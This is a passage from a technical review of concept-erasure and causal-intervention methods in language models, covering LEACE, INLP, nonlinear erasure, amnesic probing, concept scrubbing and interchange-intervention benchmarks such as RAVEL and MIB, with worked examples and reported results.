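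With two genders, both columns of Σₕ𝓏 lie along the mean difference Δμ, so the condition is just PΔμ = 0. This explains why RLACE needed only one direction. Projecting out Δμ also satisfies the condition, and *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed this projection. On word vectors, it hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the words' nearest neighbours less, but INLP did better on a test of stereotyped word associations.

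Coordinate ablation must meet the same condition, which requires holding constant every coordinate whose average differs between men and women. That could be most of the 768 coordinates.

### The smallest edit that works

Many matrices P send Δμ to zero. LEACE picks the one that changes the states least, as measured by the average squared distance between h and h′:

h′ = h − W⁺QW(h − μ).

The formula first subtracts the mean from the state. Multiplying by W, the inverse square root of the states' covariance matrix, then whitens the states, rescaling them so that every direction has variance 1 and no two perpendicular directions are correlated. Q projects the whitened state onto the columns of WΣₕ𝓏, the directions that covary with the concept. Multiplying by W⁺, the inverse of W (or its pseudoinverse if W has no inverse), undoes the whitening. The formula subtracts the result from the original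 state. This leaves the mean unchanged, which matters when the average state overlaps the concept direction, as it can in chat models.

Whitening helps because directions in the whitened space are uncorrelated exactly when they are perpendicular. In the original space, position along a direction perpendicular to Δμ can still be strongly correlated with position along Δμ. An orthogonal projection does not use that correlation, but LEACE uses it to rebuild as much of the lost component as possible from information unrelated to gender.

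For a two-valued concept, the formula reduces to

h′ = h − Δμ · [Δμᵀ Σ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [Δμᵀ Σ⁻¹Δμ],

where Σ is the covariance of all the states. The numerator measures the state with the weights Σ⁻¹Δμ, which point the same way as the best probe. The subtraction then runs along Δμ. LEACE thus reads gender along one direction and removes it along another. The ideal first round of INLP uses the probe direction for both jobs, and projecting out the mean difference uses Δμ for both.

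For example, suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The second is unrelated to gender, while the first equals 0.8 times the second, plus 0.6 for women or minus 0.6 for men. The difference between the means for women and men lies entirely along the first feature, so projecting it out is the same as setting that feature to zero.

| Edit | First feature becomes | Share of mean difference left | Mean squared change |
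|---|---|---|---|
| Project out the best probe's direction | A mixture of both | 62% | 0.22 |
| Project out the mean difference (zero the first coordinate) | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| LEACE | 0.8 × the second | 0% | 0.36 |

Zeroing the first coordinate produces a mean squared change equal to its full variance, 1. LEACE replaces the coordinate with 0.8 times the second feature, so the mean squared change is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, the variance that gender contributed. For a woman's state of (1.4, 1), zeroing gives (0, 1) and LEACE gives (0.8, 1). The component that LEACE leaves along the concept direction contains no information about gender. The method in the first row changes the state least of the three because it removes only part of the gender information.

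The condition PΔμ = 0 specifies which direction to remove but not which plane the points land on. Earlier researchers justified orthogonal projection by the fact that it moves each point to the nearest point on a given plane, but this doesn't determine which plane to use. Belrose and colleagues show that each coordinate of h′ is the best linear estimate of the old coordinate from information uncorrelated with the concept. Because this holds for every coordinate separately, LEACE remains the smallest edit even if the distance measure gives some directions more weight than others.

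An oblique projection can make a centred state longer, which an orthogonal projection never does. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of large language models, the states at certain layers of some models grew until the computation failed. They fixed this by mixing in enough of the orthogonal projection to keep the total variance from rising. Any such mixture still satisfies the condition.

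### Why part of the gap came back

After LEACE was applied to BERT's encodings of biographies, logistic regression could predict gender from them no better than chance. LEACE removed only one dimension and ran about a hundred times faster than RLACE.

| | Profession accuracy | Gap in true-positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original states | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, with a retrained profession classifier | 78.1% | 0.158 |

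The paper doesn't say clearly which classifier produced the second row, but the contrast with retraining implies that it was trained on the unedited states. That classifier evidently relied on gender, since its gap fell by more than half after the edit removed a single dimension. Belrose and colleagues don't compare this test with removing a random direction, although removing one random direction out of 768 would probably make little difference.

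Retraining recovered 0.8 points of accuracy and undid about two thirds of the reduction in the gap. Yet no linear classifier trained on the whole dataset could detect gender. How could the classifier treat men and women so differently again?

Part of the answer is that LEACE equalises averages over everyone, while the gap compares men and women within each profession. When gender and profession are correlated, the two can pull apart. Imagine 100 nurses, 90 of them women, and 100 engineers, 90 of them men. The state has one feature for profession (1 for nurses, 0 for engineers) and one for gender (1 for women, 0 for men). LEACE sets the gender feature to 0.5 for everyone and changes the profession feature like this:

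| Group | Number of people | Profession feature before | Profession feature after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women nurses | 90 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Men nurses | 10 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Women engineers | 10 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Men engineers | 90 | 0 | 0.4 |

Men and women now both average 0.5, as the theorem requires. Among nurses, however, the feature now reveals gender perfectly, which it did not do before the edit. A cut-off at 0.5 still separates the professions, but women nurses lie just above it and men nurses far above it. With a little noise in the states, the classifier would miss more of the women.

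Ravfogel and colleagues warned in 2020 that gender can be hidden in the dataset as a whole and still be readable among, say, nurses, so they trained each INLP classifier on members of one randomly chosen profession. With a profession classifier trained on the edited states, INLP reduced the gap by 48%, compared with 20% for LEACE after retraining and 25% for RLACE with one direction. INLP also lowered profession accuracy by almost 6 points. The comparison is rough because the studies prepared their data differently.

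*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) trained separate linear probes within each class of the main task and found that low leakage overall does not generally mean low leakage within each class. The paper also notes that, when task and concept are correlated, keeping the information needed for the task may unavoidably leave the concept somewhat predictable.

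A second route is the way the classifier picks a profession. Equal means guarantee that men and women get the same average score for every profession. But the classifier picks the profession with the highest score, and two groups with equal average scores can differ in how often a given profession scores highest. The experiment does not separate the two routes. In either case, LEACE protected people only as long as nobody retrained the classifier on the edited states, and many practical uses of erasure involve such retraining.

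### Nonlinear classifiers and the price of stopping them

A nonlinear classifier can tell two groups apart even when their means are equal. If half of women have a value of −2 on some feature, half have 2, and all men have 0, both groups average zero, but squaring the values separates them. On word vectors treated with INLP, a linear classifier identified gender 49% of the time and a small neural network 85%. After RLACE, similar networks exceeded 90%. The 2020 and 2022 papers both advise passing the edited states only to linear classifiers. The biography task does this, but states edited in the middle of a network pass through nonlinear layers.

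Belrose and colleagues suspect that any general method that kept every nonlinear classifier from detecting gender would also badly damage the states. In the worst case, a network could store gender in encrypted form, and removing it would be at least as hard as breaking the encryption. Since 2025, researchers have looked for methods that work on the states real networks produce.

One of these methods, from *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025), is still an orthogonal projection. It chooses the directions to remove so that the whole distribution of states, not only the mean, looks the same for men and women. It measures the difference by comparing how similar pairs of states are within each gender and across genders, using a similarity function sensitive to every aspect of a distribution. The user decides how many directions to remove, and removing more hides the concept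 better but loses more other information. Because matching distributions approximately may leave a small difference in means, one version first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, re-encode the states with a small network instead of projecting them in the original space. Their method, Obliviator, trains the network so that no smooth nonlinear function of the new code correlates with gender. It then rearranges the code to make the remaining useful information easier to preserve, and repeats both steps. If profession labels are available, Obliviator can also use them to protect the information that the task needs.

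They tested each edit with several nonlinear classifiers and used the result from the most successful one. After the best of the earlier methods they tried, which included INLP but not LEACE, a classifier could still predict gender 8 points above chance from ordinary BERT states and 14 points above chance from the states of a fine-tuned BERT. Obliviator reduced gender prediction to chance but also considerably reduced profession accuracy.

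A later method reduces this loss of profession accuracy. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder to compress each state into a code and a decoder to rebuild the state from the code plus the person's gender. Since the decoder receives gender separately, the code doesn't need to contain it, and training penalizes any dependence between the two. The decoder can rebuild the state accurately only if the code keeps everything else. The table gives the profession accuracy they report for both methods at about the same level of gender accuracy.

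| Source of the states | Gender accuracy | Obliviator | Encoder and decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 56% without profession labels, 61% with them | 74% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 56–65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion parameters | 57% | 50–70% | 76% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 63% | 66–74% | 81% |

The new method uses no profession labels. Unedited BERT states gave 79% to 81% profession accuracy in the earlier studies, so hiding gender from nonlinear classifiers now seems to lower accuracy by roughly 5 to 7 points, while LEACE lowers it by 1 or 2 points when hiding gender from linear ones. The new method's developers ran this comparison themselves, and gender accuracy in the last row is still well above chance.

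Simai and colleagues also prove that the code contains no gender information and loses nothing else, provided that the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of gender. Training on a finite sample does not guarantee either condition. The proof also assumes that gender is independent of everything else worth keeping, which is false for professions whose members are mostly men or mostly women. In simulations, small departures from this assumption did correspondingly little harm.

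The amount that must be lost may also depend on the network. Akbari and colleagues found that erasure did less damage to the states of DeepSeek and Llama than to those of BERT and GPT-2. With profession labels, it lowered DeepSeek's profession accuracy only mildly. They take this as a sign that the trade-off reflects how a particular model mixes gender with profession, and not necessarily a link between the two in the world.

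The re-encoding methods are less practical for editing a network while it runs, because they output a new code that later layers have not been trained to process. Obliviator's code may also have a different number of coordinates from the original state. A projection returns a state that fits straight back into the network, although the network might never produce that state by itself. *MANCE* (2026) addresses this last problem by restricting each edit to the region where natural hidden states lie. It can be added to INLP, LEACE or a nonlinear method, and in its tests the restriction reduced collateral damage across a wide range of settings.

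## Removing parts of speech from every layer of a language model

The biography experiments edited a state that only a classifier would use. The same kind of edit can also test whether a language model itself uses a concept. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced and named this test.

### Reading a concept and using it

A linear probe can show that a hidden state contains a word's part of speech (noun, verb, conjunction and so on), but not that the model uses this information, which may be a by-product of something else the model computes. Amnesic probing removes the information from the hidden state, then lets the model finish its computation and measures how much worse it predicts words. If the predictions are as good as before, the model probably didn't need the information from that layer on.

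Elazar and colleagues tested BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words. They used INLP to remove six grammatical properties, one at a time, from the last hidden state. The table gives percentages for four of these properties when the target word is visible in the input. In that setting, unedited BERT predicts the word correctly 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
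|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92 | 32 | 264 | 62 | 90 |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 94 | 86 | 133 | 83 | 93 |
| Start of a phrase | 85 | 59 | 36 | 94 | 94 |
| Grammatical role (41 classes) | 76 | 11 | 738 | 7 | 12 |

A probe could easily detect where phrases start, yet removing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use this information in earlier layers. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with how much removal hurt performance.

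Removing parts of speech also caused the errors one would expect from losing that information. In a second test, with the target words masked, accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Knowing the part of speech narrows the candidates far more for a conjunction than for a noun, because there are few conjunctions and thousands of nouns. Random removal lowered accuracy on both by 4 or 5 points.

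The last row of the table is harder to interpret because BERT's state has only 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions also ruins the predictions. Elazar and colleagues therefore added a second control, in which they attached the correct label to the edited state and retrained the output layer. Accuracy rose to 97% for parts of speech, higher than before the edit, because the label itself helps in guessing the word. For grammatical roles it reached only 74%, so the edit must have removed other useful information.

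*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, lists two assumptions behind amnesic probing: that the property can be read from the state, and that an edit can remove it cleanly. INLP often doesn't remove the property cleanly.

### How excess removal misplaces a concept

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech test on BERT with 18 classes, editing one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, the maximum number along which 18 class means can differ, after which no linear classifier could do better than that guess.

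The layer where an edit did the most damage also differed between the two methods. With INLP, editing layer 6 of 12 harmed word prediction most. With LEACE, edits had only mild effects until layer 8, and the largest drop in accuracy came at layer 11.

Removing too much can produce such a shift. Suppose that losing the part of speech lowers accuracy by 2 points at layer 6 and 10 points at layer 11, and that losing 343 other dimensions lowers it by 30 points at layer 6, where many later layers process the damaged state, and 15 points at layer 11. The total loss is then 32 points at layer 6 and 25 at layer 11, so layer 6 looks more important even though the part of speech matters five times as much at layer 11.

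Subtracting the effect of an equally large random edit can correct for this. The replication's random control removed 18 dimensions, which is the right size for LEACE but far too small for INLP. Elazar and colleagues subtracted a control of matching size at every layer, and their INLP results for visible words also peaked at layer 11. They used fewer classes, so the experiments differ, but the agreement suggests that the peak at layer 6 came largely from the excess removal.

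BERT may use parts of speech in earlier layers even though the effect of removing them peaks at layer 11, because it may rebuild them after an early edit. When Elazar and colleagues removed parts of speech from any of the first seven layers, new probes at later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The loss was 17 to 46 points for edits in the upper layers. After an edit at layer 11, BERT has only one layer left in which to rebuild the information.

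Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, ran the original word-prediction test with both methods. The table shows the percentage of visible words that BERT predicted correctly, with the number of directions removed in brackets.

| Property | INLP | Random control for INLP | LEACE | Random control for LEACE |
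|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73 (240) | 90 | 90 (12) | 94 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 15 (765) | 5 | 71 (45) | 94 |
| Grammatical role | 9 (779) | 5 | 87 (41) | 94 |

For the 12 parts of speech, INLP lowered accuracy by 17 points more than its control did, and LEACE by 4 points more. An experimenter using only INLP would have concluded that BERT relied on parts of speech far more heavily than one using only LEACE. In the other two rows, removing random directions lowered accuracy more than INLP did, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP gives no evidence that BERT uses the property in those cases.

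However, those two controls were too severe. The 779 random directions fill all 768 dimensions, so removing them erases the entire state, and BERT makes the same prediction for every word. INLP's directions overlap much more than random ones, and in the test with masked words, removing 738 of them reduced the number of independent dimensions in the states by only 425. A fair control must remove as many dimensions as the method does. For LEACE, that number is nearly the same as the number of directions.

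For each method, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also set as many randomly chosen coordinates to zero as the method had removed directions. This gave the same results as projecting out random directions. Projecting out the differences between class means worked about as well as LEACE in most of their tests.

### Concept scrubbing

Later layers can rebuild a concept, so removing it at one layer may understate how much the model relies on it. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to remove a measure of spatial extent from every token's state after the first block. A single attention step later, a new probe could read the measure nearly as well as before the edit.

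Belrose and colleagues introduced concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. They argue that INLP cannot be used this way because the damage would build up until the model produced gibberish. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) identifies one source of that damage. Even in a setup designed to favour learning only the concept, trained probes gave some weight to other features, so projecting out the probes' directions also removes part of those features.

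Scrubbing works through the network from the first block to the last:

1. Label every token in a large sample of text with its part of speech, and compute the states that enter the first block.
2. Fit LEACE to these states and labels.
3. Apply the edit to all the states in the sample.
4. Run the block on the edited states to obtain the next block's inputs.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each remaining block and save all the edits, which the model then applies whenever it processes new text.

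Fitting every edit on the unedited model would be simpler, but it could leave part of the concept in place. LEACE makes the class means equal only for states distributed like those used to fit it, and each edit changes the distribution at all later layers. Suppose nouns and verbs in the unedited model differ at layer 2 along the direction (1, 0). After an edit at layer 1, the first block might rebuild the distinction from other information, along (0.6, 0.8). Projecting out (1, 0) would then leave (0, 0.8), which is 80% as long as the original difference. Fitting the layer 2 edit on states from the model with layer 1 already edited would remove the whole difference.

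Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from three of Meta's 2023 LLaMA models and four of EleutherAI's Pythia models. They edited the input to each block just after the normalisation step. They fitted the edits on about 4 million tokens and tested them on another 4 million. A tagging program supplied the labels.

They measured performance in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. Lower is better. The model gives the correct next byte a typical probability of 62% at 0.69 bits per byte and 30% at 1.73.

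| Edit at every layer | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Random subspace | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.57 |
| Spectral removal (SAL) | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 4.17 |
| Guessing by word frequency alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Spectral attribute removal (SAL) is an orthogonal projection that also prevents linear classifiers from detecting the concept. Unlike LEACE, it doesn't account for correlations between features or preserve the average state. In LLaMA 7B, SAL raised the loss by 2.55 bits and LEACE by 1.04. Both edits remove the same linear information, so the extra 1.51 bits must come from other changes that SAL makes to the states. If the experimenters had used only SAL, they would have greatly overestimated the effect of losing parts of speech.

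The 1.04 bits for LEACE is also an inexact measure of the model's reliance on parts of speech. It may include damage unrelated to parts of speech, because the smallest change to the states isn't necessarily the least harmful to the layers that use them. It may also leave out some of the reliance, because LEACE leaves nonlinear traces of the concept that later layers could use.

A model that had adapted to losing part-of-speech information would predict at least as well as one that ignored context and used only word frequencies. Every model did worse than this baseline after SAL, as did three of the four Pythia models after LEACE. Those models were making confident mistakes on internal states they had never learned to handle, so their losses are a poor measure of how much they use parts of speech. The LLaMA results for LEACE, all below 2 bits, are better evidence.

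Belrose and colleagues take the results as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. Even if they are right, ablation only tests whether a model uses a concept, not how it does so, as Geiger and colleagues point out.

### The limits of the random control

For each batch of text, the experimenters drew a new random subspace with as many dimensions as LEACE removes (about 17) and projected it out at every layer. LLaMA's loss didn't change, so the damage LEACE does can't be due only to the number of dimensions it removes.

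Comparing this with the removal of a random subspace doesn't show that the damage came from losing parts of speech in particular. On average, a random subspace of k dimensions in a space of d dimensions contains k/d of the state's squared length. For 17 of LLaMA 7B's 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.4%. The subspace that separates nouns from verbs and conjunctions probably contains much more, since LEACE selects for large differences between tokens, so removing it is probably a larger edit than removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. Pythia 160M has only 768 dimensions, so a random 17-dimensional subspace contains about 2% of the squared length, and removing one noticeably raised the loss.

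*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in its own random control. Such a control cannot show whether removing a direction has an effect because of what the direction represents or only because the model uses it heavily. A stricter control would remove a subspace that carries as much of the state as the concept does, or one that encodes an unrelated concept.

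*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) used LEACE to remove negation, sentiment and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) from single layers of BERT, and compared these edits with random edits of matched energy. Removing negation at layer 11 shrank the distance between paired sentences by 0.099 on the study's relative scale, while the random edit shrank it by 0.001. The LEACE edit shrinks that distance almost by design, so the behavioural tests are more informative. The edits passed 8 of 11 checks that they affected the intended concept specifically.

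### Narrower concepts and newer models

Belrose and colleagues called for experiments on concepts much narrower than parts of speech, with tests of whether behaviour changes as expected. Kumon and Yanaka (2025) ran such an experiment in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*. They trained a small translation model, with three encoder and three decoder layers, from scratch on artificial sentences. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "gave the pen on the table to Liam". In the test sentences, such phrases described indirect objects, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat".

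The full model translated 47% of the test sentences correctly. Kumon and Yanaka switched off some of its weights and found a smaller network inside it that translated 91% correctly. Removing all information about phrase boundaries reduced this network's accuracy almost to zero. Removing only the information about boundaries of phrases attached to indirect objects reduced it much less, so the network must have had another way of handling many of these sentences. Removing the broad concept alone would not have revealed this.

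They also used word-by-word translation, which needs no grammar, to test whether scrubbing damaged other abilities. Scrubbing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy on this task from 90% to 89% in the full model, and by at most 7 points in the smaller networks. Their test of whether scrubbing was complete is less convincing. After nearly every edit, a probe did not label every word correctly in any sentence, but it could have labeled most words correctly and still failed this test.

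No published study appears to have repeated concept scrubbing on a large pretrained model newer than LLaMA and Pythia. *LIBERTy* (2026) applied LEACE to a newer model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, to erase a narrow concept, the symptoms mentioned in a medical text. But it edited an average of the token states rather than the states at every layer.

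## Neurons and learned subspaces tested on the same tasks

Most of the experiments so far edited either neurons or directions, using different tasks and metrics, so their results are hard to compare. Two benchmarks test both approaches on the same tasks with the same metrics. Both swap a concept's value for another one instead of removing the concept, which makes a failed edit easier to recognise.

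### The interchange test

Suppose researchers believe that a certain part of a language model's hidden state holds a city's country. They run the model on a sentence about Tokyo and save that part of the state at the last token of the city's name. Then they run the model on "Paris is in the country of" and replace the same part of the state for "Paris" with the saved values. The answer should change from France to Japan. They repeat the swap on "People in Paris speak", and the answer should still be French. If it changes to Japanese, the part they chose also affects the language.

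Researchers call this an interchange intervention, or activation patching. If h is the state from the Paris prompt and s the state from the Tokyo sentence, the swap produces

h′ = h − UUᵀh + UUᵀs.

The first two terms project out the concept, and the last term inserts the other city's value. When the columns of U are coordinate axes, the formula copies the chosen neurons' values from s to h.

In the earlier example with four coordinates, h was (3, 1, 2, 2), the concept direction c was (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), and an unrelated concept lay along u = (0.6, −0.8, 0, 0). Let the first two coordinates of s be 1 and 2, which gives s a component of 2 along c and −1 along u. Swapping along c produces (2.2, 0.4, 2, 2), which has a component of 2 along c and keeps h's component of 1 along u. Copying the first two coordinates from s produces (1, 2, 2, 2), which also has a component of 2 along c but changes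 the component along u from 1 to −1.

A removal is expected only to make the model worse at something, which any sufficiently damaging edit can do. A swap is a more specific test because it should produce one particular new answer, and random damage rarely does that. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) add in *RAVEL* that a swap inserts values the network computes for some real input, whereas most conceivable edits insert values that no input produces. Still, combining part of Tokyo's representation with the rest of Paris's may create a state that never occurs naturally.

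A swap preserves whatever the two states have in common. If every city's state has a component of about 50 along some direction, swapping barely changes it, while projection removes all 50. Swaps therefore can't measure how much damage a removal would do, but they do test the choice of U, which both edits share. If copying a set of neurons changes the language along with the country, zeroing those neurons will probably disturb the language too. Setting neurons to their mean is closer to a swap than zeroing them is, because the mean is the average of the values that swaps with all the reference inputs would insert.

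### How each method chooses what to swap

Differential binary masking (DBM) learns which neurons to copy:

1. Give every neuron a weight between 0 and 1.
2. Take a pair of inputs, such as the Paris prompt and the Tokyo sentence, and mix their states. A neuron with a weight of 0.3 gets 30% of its Tokyo value and 70% of its Paris value.
3. Run the rest of the network on the mixed state, and adjust the weights so that "Japan" becomes more probable. The network itself stays fixed.
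4. Repeat this over many pairs while lowering a temperature setting, which pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. The neurons whose weights end up near 1 form the chosen set.

The same mask can also select principal components or the units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). For principal components, experimenters rotate the states onto those components, apply the mask and rotate back. An SAE is a network that rewrites each hidden state as a much longer list of mostly zeros and then reconstructs the state from that list. The mask selects entries of the long list, which are called SAE units. Since the reconstruction is never exact, experimenters add the difference between the original state and its reconstruction back to the edited state.

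Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns which directions to swap. It starts with k random orthogonal directions and swaps the two states' components along them. It then adjusts the directions, while keeping the network fixed, to make the desired answer more probable. The experimenter chooses k in advance, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version called Boundless DAS that learns k too. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that many neuron swaps are special cases of DAS in which each direction is a single neuron's axis.

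### Changing one attribute and keeping the others

Huang and colleagues built RAVEL to test whether a method can isolate one attribute of a thing from its other attributes. RAVEL covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. A city, for example, has a country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. They tested Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using names and prompts for which the model usually gave the right answer, and edited the residual stream at the last token of the name.

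Each method gets one score for the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the other city's value, and another for the share that leave the other attributes unchanged. The overall score is the average of the two. The table gives the overall score in percent, averaged over the five types of thing, for names and for prompt wordings that the methods had not seen in training.

| Method | New names | New prompts |
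|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE units | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| RLACE subspace | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Neuron mask | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Neuron mask, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS, multi-task | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An edit that does nothing scores almost 50, because it never changes the target and never disturbs anything else. The neuron mask for laureates' birth years averaged 49.5, changing the birth year in 0.3% of swaps and leaving the other attributes alone in 98.6%. Across the benchmark, neuron masks did little better than leaving the model alone. The subspace found by RLACE also did little better, although the same method had hidden gender in BERT's biographies with a single direction, so making an attribute unreadable is evidently a different task from controlling it.

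The multi-task versions add a second training goal, which is that the swap should not change the answer when the prompt asks about a different attribute. Single-task training rewards only the change to the target, and the scores for a city's country, measured on new cities, show the consequence.

| Method | Country changes as intended | Other attributes stay the same | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
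| Neuron mask | 71% | 45% | 58% |
| DAS | 84% | 30% | 57% |
| Neuron mask, multi-task | 73% | 59% | 66% |
| DAS, multi-task | 66% | 83% | 74% |

Single-task DAS was better than the neuron mask at changing the country, but it disturbed the other attributes more, so the two methods scored about the same overall. Multi-task training helped both methods, but it helped DAS far more. The freedom to choose directions helped isolate the country only when the training objective included leaving the other attributes unchanged.

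Single-task DAS also scored lower than the neuron mask on Nobel laureates, with 55.5 against 57.8 for new names and 46.5 against 56.0 for new prompts. The mask did better mainly because it changed less. For new prompts, it altered the target attribute in 34% of swaps, compared with 51% for DAS, but kept the other attributes intact in 78%, compared with 42%.

Some attributes may not be separable in this model. Every supervised method had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude, although language and continent were separable. Perfect isolation would also be odd in some cases, since changing a city's country to Japan should also change its continent to Asia.

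### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

RAVEL's comparison was uneven because it picked principal components and SAE units with a linear classifier, but neurons by training on swaps. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), selected all three the same way, with a learned mask. It also added tasks in which the target is a step of a hypothetical algorithm. The score is the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer the algorithm would give.

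In the multiple-choice task, for example, the hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. Suppose one question labels its choices A to D, and the right answer is the fourth, D. In a second question, the right answer is the second choice, labelled Q. Swapping the position from the second question into the first should make the model answer B, the first question's second choice, while swapping in the letter should make it answer Q.

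The table gives some of the scores, in percent. Each is an average over the model's layers, with the best layer's score in brackets. ARC is a set of school science questions. The carry is the 1 that moves to the tens column when adding two-digit numbers. Gemma 2 has 2 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 has 8 billion.

| Target | Model | DAS | Neuron mask | Mask over principal components | Mask over SAE units | Whole state |
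|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, simple questions | Gemma 2 | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Answer position, ARC | Llama 3.1 | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Answer letter, ARC | Gemma 2 | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
| City's continent | Llama 3.1 | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| City's country | Gemma 2 | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
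| Carry | Llama 3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| Carry | Gemma 2 | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |

DAS had the best average score in 19 of the benchmark's 20 combinations of target and model. The exception was the carry in Gemma 2, where every method was at chance. Neuron masks were usually second. SAE units never had a better average than neurons in the 16 combinations that included both, and principal components had a better average than neurons in only three of 20. Mueller and colleagues suspect that principal components did badly on the simple multiple-choice questions because they were computed from only about 100 examples.

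The best-layer scores can be misleading for the answer letter. By the last layer, the final token's state holds the model's answer, so copying the whole state always transfers the letter. The averages across layers are more informative because methods score higher on them if they can isolate the letter in earlier layers, where the state also holds the letter's position.

The city scores need the same adjustment as in RAVEL. Half the test prompts ask about an attribute that the swap should leave unchanged, so a method that does nothing scores about 50. For the country attribute in Gemma 2, DAS scores 57 and the neuron mask scores 53, both close to that baseline.

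On GPT-2 small, Mueller and colleagues edited the outputs of a few attention heads in a task where the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". They measured error as how far the model's preference between the two names was from the algorithm's prediction. For the position of the repeated name, DAS and the neuron mask had nearly equal errors (2.20 and 2.22). For the name itself, DAS had a lower error than the neuron mask (2.08 versus 2.35).

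### Nonlinear entries in 2025

In 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop invited teams to improve on these results. One team entered two extensions of DAS in the causal-variable part of the contest. The first passes the learned components through a function that flattens large values. The second adds a small neural network during training so the search can combine components in more complicated ways.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report large gains over DAS on cities. In Llama 3.1, both entries averaged 70% for the country, compared with 58% for DAS, and 72% for the language, compared with 63%. For the continent, the simpler entry scored 84%, the other 83% and DAS 75%. Gains on multiple choice were smaller, such as 81% instead of 77% for the answer position in Llama 3.1. The simpler entry did no better than DAS on the carry, and neither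 entry covered Gemma 2.

A more flexible method can score higher without describing the network better. Arad and colleagues warn that such a method may itself learn the variable rather than find it in the network, and they call for further checks. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map from hidden states to variables can be any reversible function. In one experiment, they reached 100% on a name-completion task with language models whose weights were still random. That score can't reflect how the models solve the task, because untrained models can't solve it.

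### What the lead of DAS is evidence for

Their proof does not apply when the map is linear, as it is in DAS. But DAS has advantages over a neuron mask that don't depend on how the network stores information. In a state with 4,096 coordinates, a neuron mask has 4,096 weights to adjust, while 16 directions have about 65,000. DAS with k directions can also choose the subspace spanned by any k neurons. If both searches were perfect, DAS would therefore do at least as well as a mask of k neurons on its training examples, even in a network that stored every concept on single neurons.

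DAS also trains its directions on the same effect that the test measures. *CausalGym* (2024) checked how much this matters with a control task. For a grammatical distinction such as "he" or "she", the control replaces the two correct next words with "dog" and "give" and learns a new direction for them. Those words have no connection to the sentences, so any effect in the control task comes from the search for a direction. The method's selectivity is its original effect minus this control effect.

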